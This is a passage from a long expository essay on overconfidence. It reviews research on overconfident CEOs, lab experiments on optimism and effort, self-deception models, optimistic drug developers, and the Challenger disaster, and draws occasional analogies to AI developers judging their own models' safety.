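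*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) offers some support for the measure. It draws on four-hour interviews in which a consulting firm assessed candidates for senior jobs, usually before they became CEOs. Of the 67 candidates who went on to run public companies, nine were Longholders. The interviewers gave these nine lower ratings for analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people.

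The Longholders also had lower ratings for creativity and general ability. If that is typical, the extra patents probably come from a willingness to fund uncertain research rather than from better ideas. But nine people are too few to settle the matter, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

### The same confidence in acquisitions

Longholders look much worse in Malmendier and Tate's study of 394 large American firms, also from 1980 to 1994. They made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for other CEOs. When a Longholder announced a deal, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% relative to the market over three days, against 0.12% when another CEO did. Longholders were about a tenth of the CEOs but accounted for nearly half of the $4.4 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around acquisition announcements.

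These losses reflect what investors expected, not how the deals turned out. Still, investors put money on their expectations and had no obvious reason to be unfair to CEOs who held options.

Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that confidence helps with research because it counteracts caution, but does more harm in acquisitions because CEOs overestimate how well they can control a larger business. Part of the contrast may also come from how researchers measure success. Failed research projects leave no patents, so patent counts mostly record successes, while a fall in the acquirer's share price reflects the expected costs as well as the benefits.

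The studies may describe different CEOs. Malmendier and Tate found the shareholder losses among Longholders. With Holder 67, the measure that Galasso and Simcoe used, Malmendier and Tate's result depended on how many days they examined and whether they included failed bids. The two measures overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.47. Some CEOs fit both descriptions, such as Colgate-Palmolive's Reuben Mark, a Longholder who made four acquisitions in 11 years and was also one of the overconfident CEOs in the patent study.

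If the contrast is real, it fits the invented payoffs in the opening section, where the same error did more damage at release than when funding a project. A company can fund research in stages and stop when the results are poor, but it pays for an acquisition all at once and can't easily undo it. Launching a product falls in between. Kraft, Dickler and Withers, in *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?*, cite a study by Simon and Houghton in which overconfident managers tended to introduce risky, pioneering products, which did worse than products that made smaller advances.

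### Boards that know when to object

A board of directors could keep the benefits of an overconfident CEO while preventing their worst mistakes. Kraft and colleagues tested this with high-technology firms in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. They counted breakthroughs, defined as the 1% of patents with the most citations. They considered a board expert if its directors had served at other firms that produced breakthroughs, and powerful if it could influence the CEO's decisions.

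Kraft and colleagues did not expect overconfidence to produce more breakthroughs by itself. Overconfident CEOs are more eager to try difficult things, but they also spread resources too thinly and ignore unwelcome information. When the board had both expertise and power, however, overconfidence was associated with an increase in breakthroughs equal to 128% of the sample average. Among firms with overconfident CEOs, those whose boards had power but no expertise had the fewest breakthroughs, fewer even than those whose boards had neither.

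A likely explanation is that a powerful board can stop a project but needs expertise to know which projects to stop. Directors who don't understand the technology may block the strangest proposals, including the few that would have become breakthroughs. But the boards were not assigned at random, and a firm already close to a breakthrough may find it easier to recruit experienced directors.

A change in the law provides better evidence that oversight itself matters. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* examines firms before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the supervision of American companies. After the act, overconfident CEOs invested less and took less risk, and their firms improved in operating performance, market value and performance after acquisitions. Firms that already met the law's requirements showed no such changes, so the law is a more likely cause than a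 general change in the economy. Some of the lost investment may have been useful research, but the higher market value suggests that shareholders gained overall.

### Patents, profits and the public

More patents do not necessarily make a firm more valuable. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no sign that overconfident CEOs' firms had lower sales, returns on assets or market values relative to assets. In innovative industries, these CEOs were also better at turning growth opportunities into market value. The extra research does not seem to have hurt shareholders, at least among the CEOs the researchers could classify.

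The public may gain more than the shareholders do. The extra citations suggest that other inventors built on the work, and even a failed project can show competitors what not to try. But some of a firm's gain may be its rivals' loss. If an overconfident CEO's company beats a competitor to a patent by six months, it may take the whole market, while the public gets the invention only six months sooner. In an acquisition, when the buyer pays too much, the sellers gain part of what its shareholders lose, so society loses less than the fall in the buyer's shares suggests.

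Neither patents nor share prices fully reflect harm to people outside the firm. This would matter a great deal for a company deciding whether to release a powerful AI model, though it may matter little for a furniture maker.

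## Experiments on optimism, effort and performance

An overconfident CEO may also differ from a realistic one in ability, taste for risk or the state of their firm, so we can't tell from patent records what effect the confidence itself had. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people to make more hopeful. The groups should then otherwise differ only by chance, so a reliable difference in their work must come from what the experimenters told them.

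### Raising hopes before a test

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, used false feedback to change how well people expected to do. In one experiment, 102 people recruited online practised guessing the ages of strangers in photographs. The researchers then told some of them to expect 70% correct answers on the real test and the others to expect 30%, regardless of their practice scores. Each correct answer on the test earned an entry in a lottery for $50.

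The feedback changed what people expected. The encouraged group predicted they would score 66%, and the discouraged group predicted 44%. But the encouraged group actually scored 43% and the discouraged group 39%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Trying harder may not help much with guessing ages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with maths questions and 203 new people. The encouraged group expected to score 68% and scored 45%, while the discouraged group expected 47% and scored 44%. The discouraged group's expectations were close to accurate on average, and being more realistic barely lowered their scores.

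Other participants read about the experiments and predicted the results, with a chance of a prize for accuracy. They expected optimism to help far more than it did.

| Test | Encouraged group's score | Discouraged group's score | Gap (percentage points) | Gap observers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 | 28.9 |
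| Maths, online, with a third group that got no feedback | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 | 14.6 |
| Finding a hidden figure in pictures | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 | 17.2 |

The discouraged group's lead in the fourth row probably reflects a chance difference in ability, because it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The first maths result is compatible with a true gain of up to about 7 percentage points, but not with the 12-point gain that observers expected.

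The observers had partly overestimated how much the feedback would change people's hopes. But when the researchers told 60 new observers exactly how hopeful each group had been before the age-guessing test, these observers still expected a 14-point gap between the groups.

Tenney and colleagues also tested whether observers exaggerated the effect of optimism only because the researchers had drawn their attention to it. They gave 135 students several facts about each of 30 people who had taken the maths test, including age, practice score and time spent. The students still predicted higher scores for people from the encouraged group. In a last experiment, nine students judged 99 test-takers. They gave too much weight to the test-takers' optimism, although they also gave too much weight to practice scores.

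### What the extra time achieved

Optimism did affect persistence. In the experiment with pictures, 310 people looked for Waldo, a cartoon figure hidden in crowded scenes, and could give up on any picture and go to the next. The researchers told some that they would probably beat 75% of other people and told the rest that they would probably finish in the bottom 25%. The encouraged group spent 15.0 minutes on the 12 pictures, about a fifth longer than the discouraged group, which spent 12.4. The encouraged group found 5.6 Waldos on average, and the discouraged group found 5.3.

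The discouraged group found one Waldo every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, the encouraged group's extra 2.6 minutes would have produced about 1.1 more Waldos, but the actual difference was 0.3 and could be due to chance. A likely reason is that people find the easy Waldos quickly, so optimism mainly adds time on pictures they have already searched without success, where they find fewer Waldos per minute than average.

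Tenney and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Bouffard-Bouchard (1990) gave 64 undergraduates false feedback about their skill at a word task. The more confident students completed more problems but did not get more of them right. Locke and colleagues (1984) likewise found that confidence had no effect on performance in an easy task with a time limit, where persistence could make little difference.

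Tenney and colleagues point out that optimism can still help by getting people to try something at which they succeed, and that it might help more with tasks where effort alone decides the result. Their participants were North American, which may matter. In an earlier study that Tenney and colleagues cite, early success motivated North Americans more than early failure did, but the reverse was true of Japanese participants.

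### Accurate when deciding, hopeful when working

People tend to recommend more optimism for motivation than for making decisions. Tenney and colleagues, for example, told 80 people about Jane, who had invested in a business with a known chance of success, and asked what she should believe that chance was. When Jane needed motivation to work hard, they recommended a belief about 8 percentage points above the truth. When she had to make important decisions, such as planning her other finances, they recommended one about 2 points above it, which was not reliably different from the truth.

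Participants seemed to expect optimism to help mainly when a person has control over the result. Another 305 people considered someone who had a 70% chance of success but believed it was 85%. They thought her optimism would raise her real chance by about 3 percentage points if she had a lot of control, but by only half a point if she had little.

Even when people advise hard workers to be optimistic, they may mean "keep your spirits up" rather than "believe something false". *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?* reports a study that gave 663 American students similar stories. When asked the same questions as in past work, the students favoured optimism. When asked different questions, they did not recommend overestimating the likelihood of success.

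People can also prefer pessimism when the danger is serious. In *Do people desire optimism from others during a novel global crisis?*, Miller, Strueder and colleagues (2023) asked participants what other people should believe about the COVID-19 pandemic. When a bad outcome worried participants a lot, they generally wanted others to overestimate its risk, often because this would encourage precautions. For good outcomes, they preferred more accurate estimates.

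### Entering a contest against other volunteers

In the maths and Waldo experiments, everybody had to take the test. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the decision to take part. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out neither gained nor lost. In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on the players' scores on a later test of skill.

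Suppose the market has room for four. If nine people enter, four share $50 and five lose $10 each, so together the entrants break even. If ten enter, they lose $10 in total.

More players entered when skill determined the rankings. Their forecasts of how many others would enter were fairly accurate, so they had not simply overlooked the competition. Many expected the average entrant to lose money but thought they would do better themselves.

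Entry rose further when Camerer and Lovallo told recruits in advance that skill would affect their earnings. This attracted people who thought they were good at such tests, and as a group the entrants usually lost money in the rounds that depended on skill. The volunteers seemed to forget that their competitors had also signed up because they were confident in their skill, an error Camerer and Lovallo called "reference group neglect".

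Grieco and Hogarth explain entry differently. They suggest that people may prefer to bet on uncertain events in areas where they feel competent, as a football fan might rather bet on a match than on a coin toss at the same odds. Overconfidence itself plays no role in this explanation. But their experiment also found reference group neglect, the failure to consider who else is competing, so that finding does not depend on Camerer and Lovallo's explanation.

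The excess entry also depends on the task. In other market-entry experiments, such as Moore and Cain's (2007), too many people entered markets with easy tasks and too few entered markets with difficult ones. A hard research problem may therefore attract too few people.

### Experiments where confidence changed effort

Some newer experiments have found clearer benefits. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) raised some people's confidence with an easy general-knowledge quiz and lowered others' with a hard one. Overconfident people then put more effort into a team task and relied less on their teammates' work, and their teams earned more revenue.

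The rules of the task help explain why the result differs from that of the Waldo experiment. Effort was more productive for able people, and teammates' efforts reinforced each other, whereas another minute of looking for Waldo may achieve nothing. Team members also tend to put in too little effort. If two people split their revenue equally, each does all of her own work but receives only half of what it earns. A member who overrates her ability may work closer to the amount that is best for the team, although she may leave herself worse off.

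Confidence can also affect which jobs people choose. *Confidence and career choices* reports an experiment in which raising people's confidence made them more likely to choose pay that depended heavily on ability over a fixed wage. This helps able people who had been too modest, but less able people can lose money.

How hard people work also depends on what they are confident about. In *Confidence in Knowledge or Confidence in the Ability to Learn*, Fischer and Sliwka (2018) let students choose how intensively to prepare for a test that paid a reward for reaching a set score. The researchers varied the feedback students received about how much they already knew and how well they could learn. A student who thinks she already knows enough to pass has little reason to study, while one who thinks she learns quickly has more reason to. Fischer and Sliwka concluded that it is a mistake to treat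 confidence as a single thing when explaining how hard people choose to work.

Their distinction resembles the one between difficulty and tractability. A researcher who thinks alignment is easy may relax, like the student who thinks she already knows enough, but one who thinks it is tractable has a reason to work harder.

In *How do judgmental overconfidence and overoptimism shape innovative activity?*, Herz, Schunk and Zehnder found that overoptimistic people innovated more in the laboratory, while people who were too sure of their own judgement innovated less. Someone certain that she already knows the best method has little reason to try another. Among the discouraged Canadian inventors, optimism similarly predicted spending, but overconfidence in their own judgement did not.

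Confidence might also reduce effort by changing how people interpret criticism. *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, a registered plan for an experiment with about 2,000 participants, would measure how people think they rank on a logic quiz, whether they believe their evaluator judges performance, and how hard they then work. Researchers could use these measures to detect people who overrate their work, get a poor evaluation, decide the evaluator doesn't reward good work, and stop trying.

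### When self-deception could be useful

The tests above mostly measured what people did after starting. A better argument for false hope is that accurate beliefs may prevent people from starting at all. Bénabou and Tirole modeled this problem in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002).

In the model, people give immediate costs and benefits extra weight. A researcher may sincerely plan on Sunday to begin a difficult project on Monday, because both the effort and the reward are still in the future. On Monday only the effort is immediate, so she puts the project off.

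Let β be the weight she gives to a later reward compared with an immediate one. She starts only if β × (believed chance of success) × (prize) exceeds the effort required. Suppose β is 0.7, the prize is 10 and the effort is 4 on the same scale. On Sunday she would want to start any project with a chance above 40%, because its expected prize is more than 4. On Monday she will start only if she believes the chance is above 57%.

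A project with a true chance of 50% falls between these thresholds. It is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average, but on Monday the prize feels worth only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, less than the cost of 4. If she believed the chance was 60%, the prize would feel worth 4.2 and she would begin.

But with this belief she would also start a project with a true chance of 35%, which loses 0.5 on average. If she puts the chance of success at 60% for both kinds of project, she gains 1 on each good one and loses 0.5 on each bad one. Her optimism therefore helps overall only if she meets more than one good project for every two bad ones.

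Bénabou and Tirole show that when costs vary, the most useful belief is the true chance divided by β. A 50% chance should feel like 71%, and a 35% chance should feel like 50%. With these beliefs, she starts the first project and rejects the second. But she has to know the true chance to calculate the exaggerated one, and then forget it.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people do something like this through selective memory, for example by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of failure. This can backfire if they know they are doing it. Suppose half of a researcher's projects get a bad review and have a 25% chance of success, while the rest have a 75% chance. If she remembers the reviews, she starts only the projects with a 75% chance. If she forgets every bad review and knows that she does, she can't infer anything from remembering no criticism, so she gives every project a 50% chance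 and starts none of them.

If a bad review meant a 45% chance instead, forgetting bad reviews would help. Every project would then seem to have a 60% chance, so she would start them all, which would be the right choice because even those with bad reviews would be worth doing.

In the model, a confident person can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose a researcher thinks her project has a 60% chance of success, and a pilot study would show that the chance is either 50% or 70%. The project is worth pursuing either way, but she would lose the will to continue at 50%, so she is better off without the pilot. If the pilot could instead reveal a chance of 30% or 90%, she should run it, because it might save her from a bad project.

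Charles Darwin guarded against selective memory by writing down at once any fact that went against his general results. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he said he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

A researcher can also overcome procrastination without a false belief. If a funder paid the researcher in the example 1 on the day she started, her immediate cost would fall from 4 to 3. She would then begin the project with a 50% chance, which would still feel worth 3.5, but not the one with a 35% chance, which would feel worth only about 2.5. The payment would get her to start, as optimism was supposed to, while leaving her estimates accurate.

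When the benefits come first and the harm comes later, undue pessimism can improve decisions. Bénabou and Tirole's example is smoking, which gives immediate pleasure but carries a delayed health risk. The same logic applies to a product release that brings an immediate gain of 4 and a 50% chance of later harm worth 10. The expected harm is 5, so the release is a mistake, but to someone with a β of 0.7 the harm feels like 3.5, so she releases the product. If she instead believes the chance of harm is 60%, it feels like 4.2 and she holds back.

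### From short tests to years of research

The maths results provide little direct evidence about research careers. Participants had at most 90 seconds for each question, so optimism could do little to help them by making them persist. In research, the decision to continue can matter more than performance on any given day. If optimism made a researcher persist for a fifth longer, as it did in the Waldo experiment, she would spend six years on a project she would otherwise have abandoned after five.

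The value of that sixth year depends on why the first five produced nothing. Waldo was in every picture, so a careful enough search would find him. An alignment researcher doesn't know whether her method can be made to work at all, and a long failure is evidence that it can't. The value of her extra year could therefore fall off even more sharply than the value of extra minutes spent looking for Waldo. The sixth year could also be worth more than the earlier ones if she spent those building tools and skills that later work can use.

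Poor feedback makes the effects of optimism last longer. In the laboratory, a false belief had to last only until the end of a short test. A researcher with no clear measure of progress can believe for years that she is close to success. This belief may keep her going through dull but useful work, but without a clear measure it is also easier for her to remember only the encouraging results.

Bénabou and Tirole's model fits research better than a quiz, because in research the effort comes long before the reward. But most researchers have salaries, colleagues and supervisors, which give them immediate reasons to work. The case for self-deception is stronger for someone working alone without pay, like many of the Canadian inventors.

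The losses in Camerer and Lovallo's game are also a poor guide to how much excess entry harms a research field. The game had a fixed prize of $50, so an extra player could not add to it. An extra researcher may find something that nobody else would have found, even if she overestimated her chances of success. But if ten teams rush to test the same idea, each may have failed to consider how many other capable people had it too.

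The advice to be accurate when deciding and hopeful when working is difficult to follow in research, because researchers have to reconsider after each result whether to go on. A researcher could separate the two by writing down, before starting, what the method must achieve by a certain date for the work to continue, such as detecting a flaw that a colleague has planted in a model. The colleague would judge whether the method had succeeded, and the researcher could be as hopeful as she liked until then.

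## Drug developers and shuttle managers judging their own product ready

A researcher who is too hopeful about a project mostly wastes time and money. Too much hope when judging whether a product is ready can hurt the people who use it. Makers of cancer drugs and managers of the American space shuttle had to make this judgment about their own products, and both left detailed records.

### Small firms with one drug

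In the United States, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. Phase I tests safety in a small group. Phase II tests whether the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III tests this in up to several thousand. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites figures for the share of drugs reaching each step that pass it: 52% for Phase I, 29% for Phase II, 58% for Phase III and 91% for the FDA's final review. About 8% get through all four steps.

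In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature firms, which had other drugs on the market or about to reach it, developed 139 of them. Early-stage firms, which had revenues of $30 million or less and often only one drug in trials, developed the other 96. Guedj and Scharfstein expected managers of early-stage firms to be reluctant to stop developing a drug after Phase I, because the firm might then have to close.

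| | Mature firms | All early-stage firms | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Share entering Phase II within two years | 45% | 61% | 51% | 76% |
| Share of those entering Phase III within three more years | 35% | 14% | 25% | 3% |

The early-stage firms were more likely to take their drugs to Phase II, but those drugs then did worse. Tumours shrank in an average of 6% of patients in the early-stage firms' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature firms' trials. Among drugs that entered Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8% of the early-stage firms' drugs and 29% of the mature firms'.

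The early-stage firms with the most cash did worst, so lack of money doesn't explain the failures. These firms took 31 of their 41 drugs into Phase II, and only one reached Phase III within three years.

Part of the gap at Phase III was a difference in speed. When Guedj and Scharfstein recorded each drug's latest status, 32% of the early-stage firms' Phase II drugs (19 of 59) were in Phase III, seeking approval or on sale, compared with 44% of the mature firms' (28 of 63). That gap is much smaller than the one between 14% and 35%.

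A firm might also reasonably take more risk on a drug that could earn more. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test partly on commercial grounds. But when Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for each drug's market size and the novelty of its approach, the early-stage firms were still more likely to go ahead. Their successful drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year compared with $99.7 million for the mature firms' drugs. However, only seven of the early-stage firms' drugs reached the market, and a small firm may sell less of an equally good drug.

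A lower standard for entering Phase II cannot be the whole explanation either. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and run equally good trials, the less selective early-stage firms should have taken at least as large a share of their drugs to Phase III as the mature firms did. On the table's timetable, they took 8% of all their drugs that far, while the mature firms took 16%. The early-stage firms may have had weaker drugs from the start, or less skill at running trials.

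### Incentive, optimism or motivated belief

Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the pattern to managers' incentives. In their model, a firm should proceed to Phase II if the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of the trial, is at least the drug's value if the firm stops. A manager whose job depends on the drug also counts a private benefit from continuing.

Suppose a Phase II trial costs $20 million, success would be worth $100 million, and the abandoned drug would be worth nothing. The firm should go ahead if the chance of success is above 20%. A manager who personally values continuing at $10 million will go ahead if the chance is above 10%. So will a manager with no personal stake who overestimates every drug's chances by ten percentage points. Both managers make the same decisions, and Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that the private benefit in their model could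 equally represent over-optimism.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need managers' confidential forecasts, preferably with a reward for accuracy. They would also need to change what a manager stands to lose, for example by guaranteeing her an equally good job if she stops the trial.

| Why she continues | Her private forecast | What the job guarantee would change |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: she knows the drug is poor but wants to keep her job | Accurate | Her decision, but not her forecast |
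| Honest optimism: she misjudges the evidence | Too high | Neither |
| Motivated belief: her stake in the drug makes her think it is better than it is | Too high | Both |

Guedj and Scharfstein had records of decisions and results but no forecasts, so their data can't separate the three reasons. Comparing richer and poorer firms doesn't help, because cash lets a manager act on any of them. A manager's trades in the firm's shares might be better evidence, as chief executives' stock options were, because a manager who knew that her only drug was poor would have a reason to sell.

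There is better evidence that incentives matter. Da Rin and colleagues examined 3,802 drug projects at 42 large companies between 2006 and 2020. The share of these companies that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs that moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. At companies with such pay, drugs developed in-house did worse in Phase II relative to drugs licensed from other firms.

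The same pay did no such harm in Phases I and III. Da Rin and colleagues argue that managers have the most private information about a drug just before Phase II. Before Phase I, companies collect fairly standard safety data, and before Phase III, they have Phase II results and must justify a much larger cost.

Honest optimism alone would not predict this pattern, because it should not vary with a bonus. But the managers may have known that the drugs were weak, or the bonus may have led them to see weak evidence as strong. Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug company GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." In a review that Da Rin and colleagues quote, the drug company AstraZeneca found that 5 of 28 projects that failed in Phase II for lack of effect had entered it on weak clinical evidence. The review suggested that yearly targets for the number of advancing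 projects might be to blame.

### Two estimates of the shuttle's risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets had failed, and hot gas had burned through. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight.

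Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given launch at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The two estimates differ by less than one percentage point, far less than the ten-point errors in the release example from the opening section. But over 100 flights, the engineers' estimate implies losing about one shuttle and its crew, while the managers' estimate implies a 99.9% chance of losing none.

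The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

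Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers whose company built the engines were the most optimistic of the three, with an estimate more than 30 times lower than Marshall's.

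The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about right, if slightly optimistic.

### What 24 successes could show

Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the first 24 had all returned safely. Feynman found that officials often accepted a known risk because an earlier flight had taken the same risk and survived. But even if every flight independently had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

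| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance that 24 flights in a row succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The 24 successes were therefore only about 1.27 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers' (99.98 ÷ 79). Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the first flight should have put the chance that the managers' estimate was right at 56% after the 24th. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times as likely on the engineers' estimate, so it should have cut that 56% to about 0.1%.

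If the shuttle's failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of about 300 successful launches in a row would be less than 5%. NASA would have needed a run that long as strong evidence against that rate, and a run of about 300,000 as equally strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. No launch record could have supported the managers' figure, so only a thorough understanding of the parts could have justified it.

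Flights that return safely can also reveal design faults. On several earlier missions, hot gas had eroded O-rings, which the designers had not expected. In one case, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test. Officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but engineers would say that its design has failed, not that it has a safety factor of three.

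Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what it predicted. The weather before Challenger's launch was colder than for any earlier launch. The calculation above assumes that every flight is equally risky, so it gives too much weight to the record from warmer days.

Standards for the engines loosened in a similar way. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA limited such blades to 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Some people then argued that a crack should not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

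Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The need for funding would have given them an incentive to state the figure whether or not they believed it. If they did believe it, that could have been an honest mistake or a motivated belief, and Feynman had no way to tell which.

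### How routine moved the standard

The commission put much of the blame on managers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the commission's finding that managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, "came to accept" the seal problem "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk". The sociologist Diane Vaughan also first assumed that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes how more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents changed her mind.

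After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the year's remaining flights. Members of the commission thought he had ignored the rule. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review but did not halt flights, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle. NASA's procedures required engineers to decide whether the risks that remained after their safety work were acceptable.

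In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan explains how engineers came to accept more damage to the shuttle boosters. When a flight came back with unexpected damage, they first treated it as a heightened risk. They then looked for the cause, made a repair or a calculation, and concluded that such damage was acceptable. The next flights often showed no damage, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

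Small steps of this kind add up quickly. If each decision allowed erosion a fifth deeper than the one before, six decisions would roughly triple the allowed depth without anyone having approved a large change.

Vaughan found in the records that shuttle managers and engineers had agreed for years, which is evidence against the view that wishful managers kept overruling worried engineers. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written the analyses that supported earlier flights. They had also once secured a two-month launch delay, which managers would hardly have allowed if they had cared only about the schedule. The commission missed some of this because, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, it questioned only the seven who had opposed launching.

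Vaughan rejected Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette because engineers had analysed the damage rather than just trusting their luck. But by her own account, the success of later missions helped convince them that the analysis was right, so over many meetings they still made the same weak inference from a run of successes.

Her account also explains the O-ring decisions better than it explains the estimate of 1 in 100,000. An engineer could accept a 1 in 100 risk in an experimental spacecraft and sign the form without fooling herself about the number. The managers' estimate was a thousand times lower, and following a procedure for O-rings would not produce it.

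Vaughan also agrees that pressure to launch played a critical role. One booster manager told her that faulty parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings, because without parachutes the boosters sank and NASA had to pay for new ones. Eroded O-rings cost little until one failed. If money and deadlines decide which problems get attention, an organisation can end up with a convenient belief even if each member reasons honestly about the evidence they see. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, said "You make us sound like puppets," because he thought Vaughan left too little room for individual choice.

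The two accounts suggest different remedies. If particular managers were too hopeful, NASA could replace them, but if the routine was at fault, their successors would gradually make the same mistakes. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had again often accepted critical risks without good evidence. This recurrence 17 years later favours Vaughan's explanation.

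### What an outside regulator adds

NASA both built the shuttle and decided when it was safe to fly, much as AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models. A drug company also makes many decisions itself, including whether to start Phase II trials, the decision in which Guedj and Scharfstein found excessive optimism. But it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Most of the poor drugs that early-stage firms pushed forward therefore wasted shareholders' money and trial patients' time but never reached the public.

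The FDA also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show in trials that its drug is safe and works. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden fell on the engineers who warned about the cold. They did not have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. There was so little evidence about cold launches that whichever side had to prove its case would probably have lost.

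The FDA turns down only about 9% of drugs at final review, but the review also affects which drugs get that far. Companies know what evidence the agency will want, so they have reason to abandon a drug earlier if they can't provide it.

NASA had safety reviews, some of them adversarial, but the reviewers relied on the people they were checking. According to Vaughan, day-long arguments among engineers at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally and did not hear about a problem unless NASA's engineers considered it serious. *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the commission's report, notes that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) lists the commission's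 other criticisms, including that safety groups were not independent of the organisations they checked.

After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. This gave safety staff more standing, but they still worked for the organisation that wanted to launch. The Columbia investigators later described a safety system that again lacked resources, independence and authority.

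An organisation can still check its own work well. Feynman praised the shuttle's software, which a separate group tested as a suspicious customer would. Programmers treated any error this group found as very serious and traced its origin, and the group had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Here too, they treated a good record as a reason to relax the precautions that may have produced it.

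An outside regulator makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to work. It also needs something to measure. A company can test a drug on thousands of patients and stop if too many fall ill, but NASA could not fly hundreds of crews to find out how often a shuttle failed. A regulator would have known no more than the engineers about how the O-rings behaved in the cold, but if it had the power to refuse a launch, it could have kept Challenger on the ground until someone had tested them.

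## Models of groups with one overconfident member

Most of the discouraged Canadian inventors who carried on earned little or nothing, but a few gave the public products that would otherwise not have existed. A belief can be bad for the person who holds it and good for everyone else, or the reverse. We can rarely tell from history which has happened, because nobody can rerun the development of a science without its most stubborn members. Philosophers have therefore built simple mathematical models of groups. These models show exactly why an overconfident member helps or harms the others, but not how often real groups meet the models' conditions.

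### Why a field wants someone on the unlikely method

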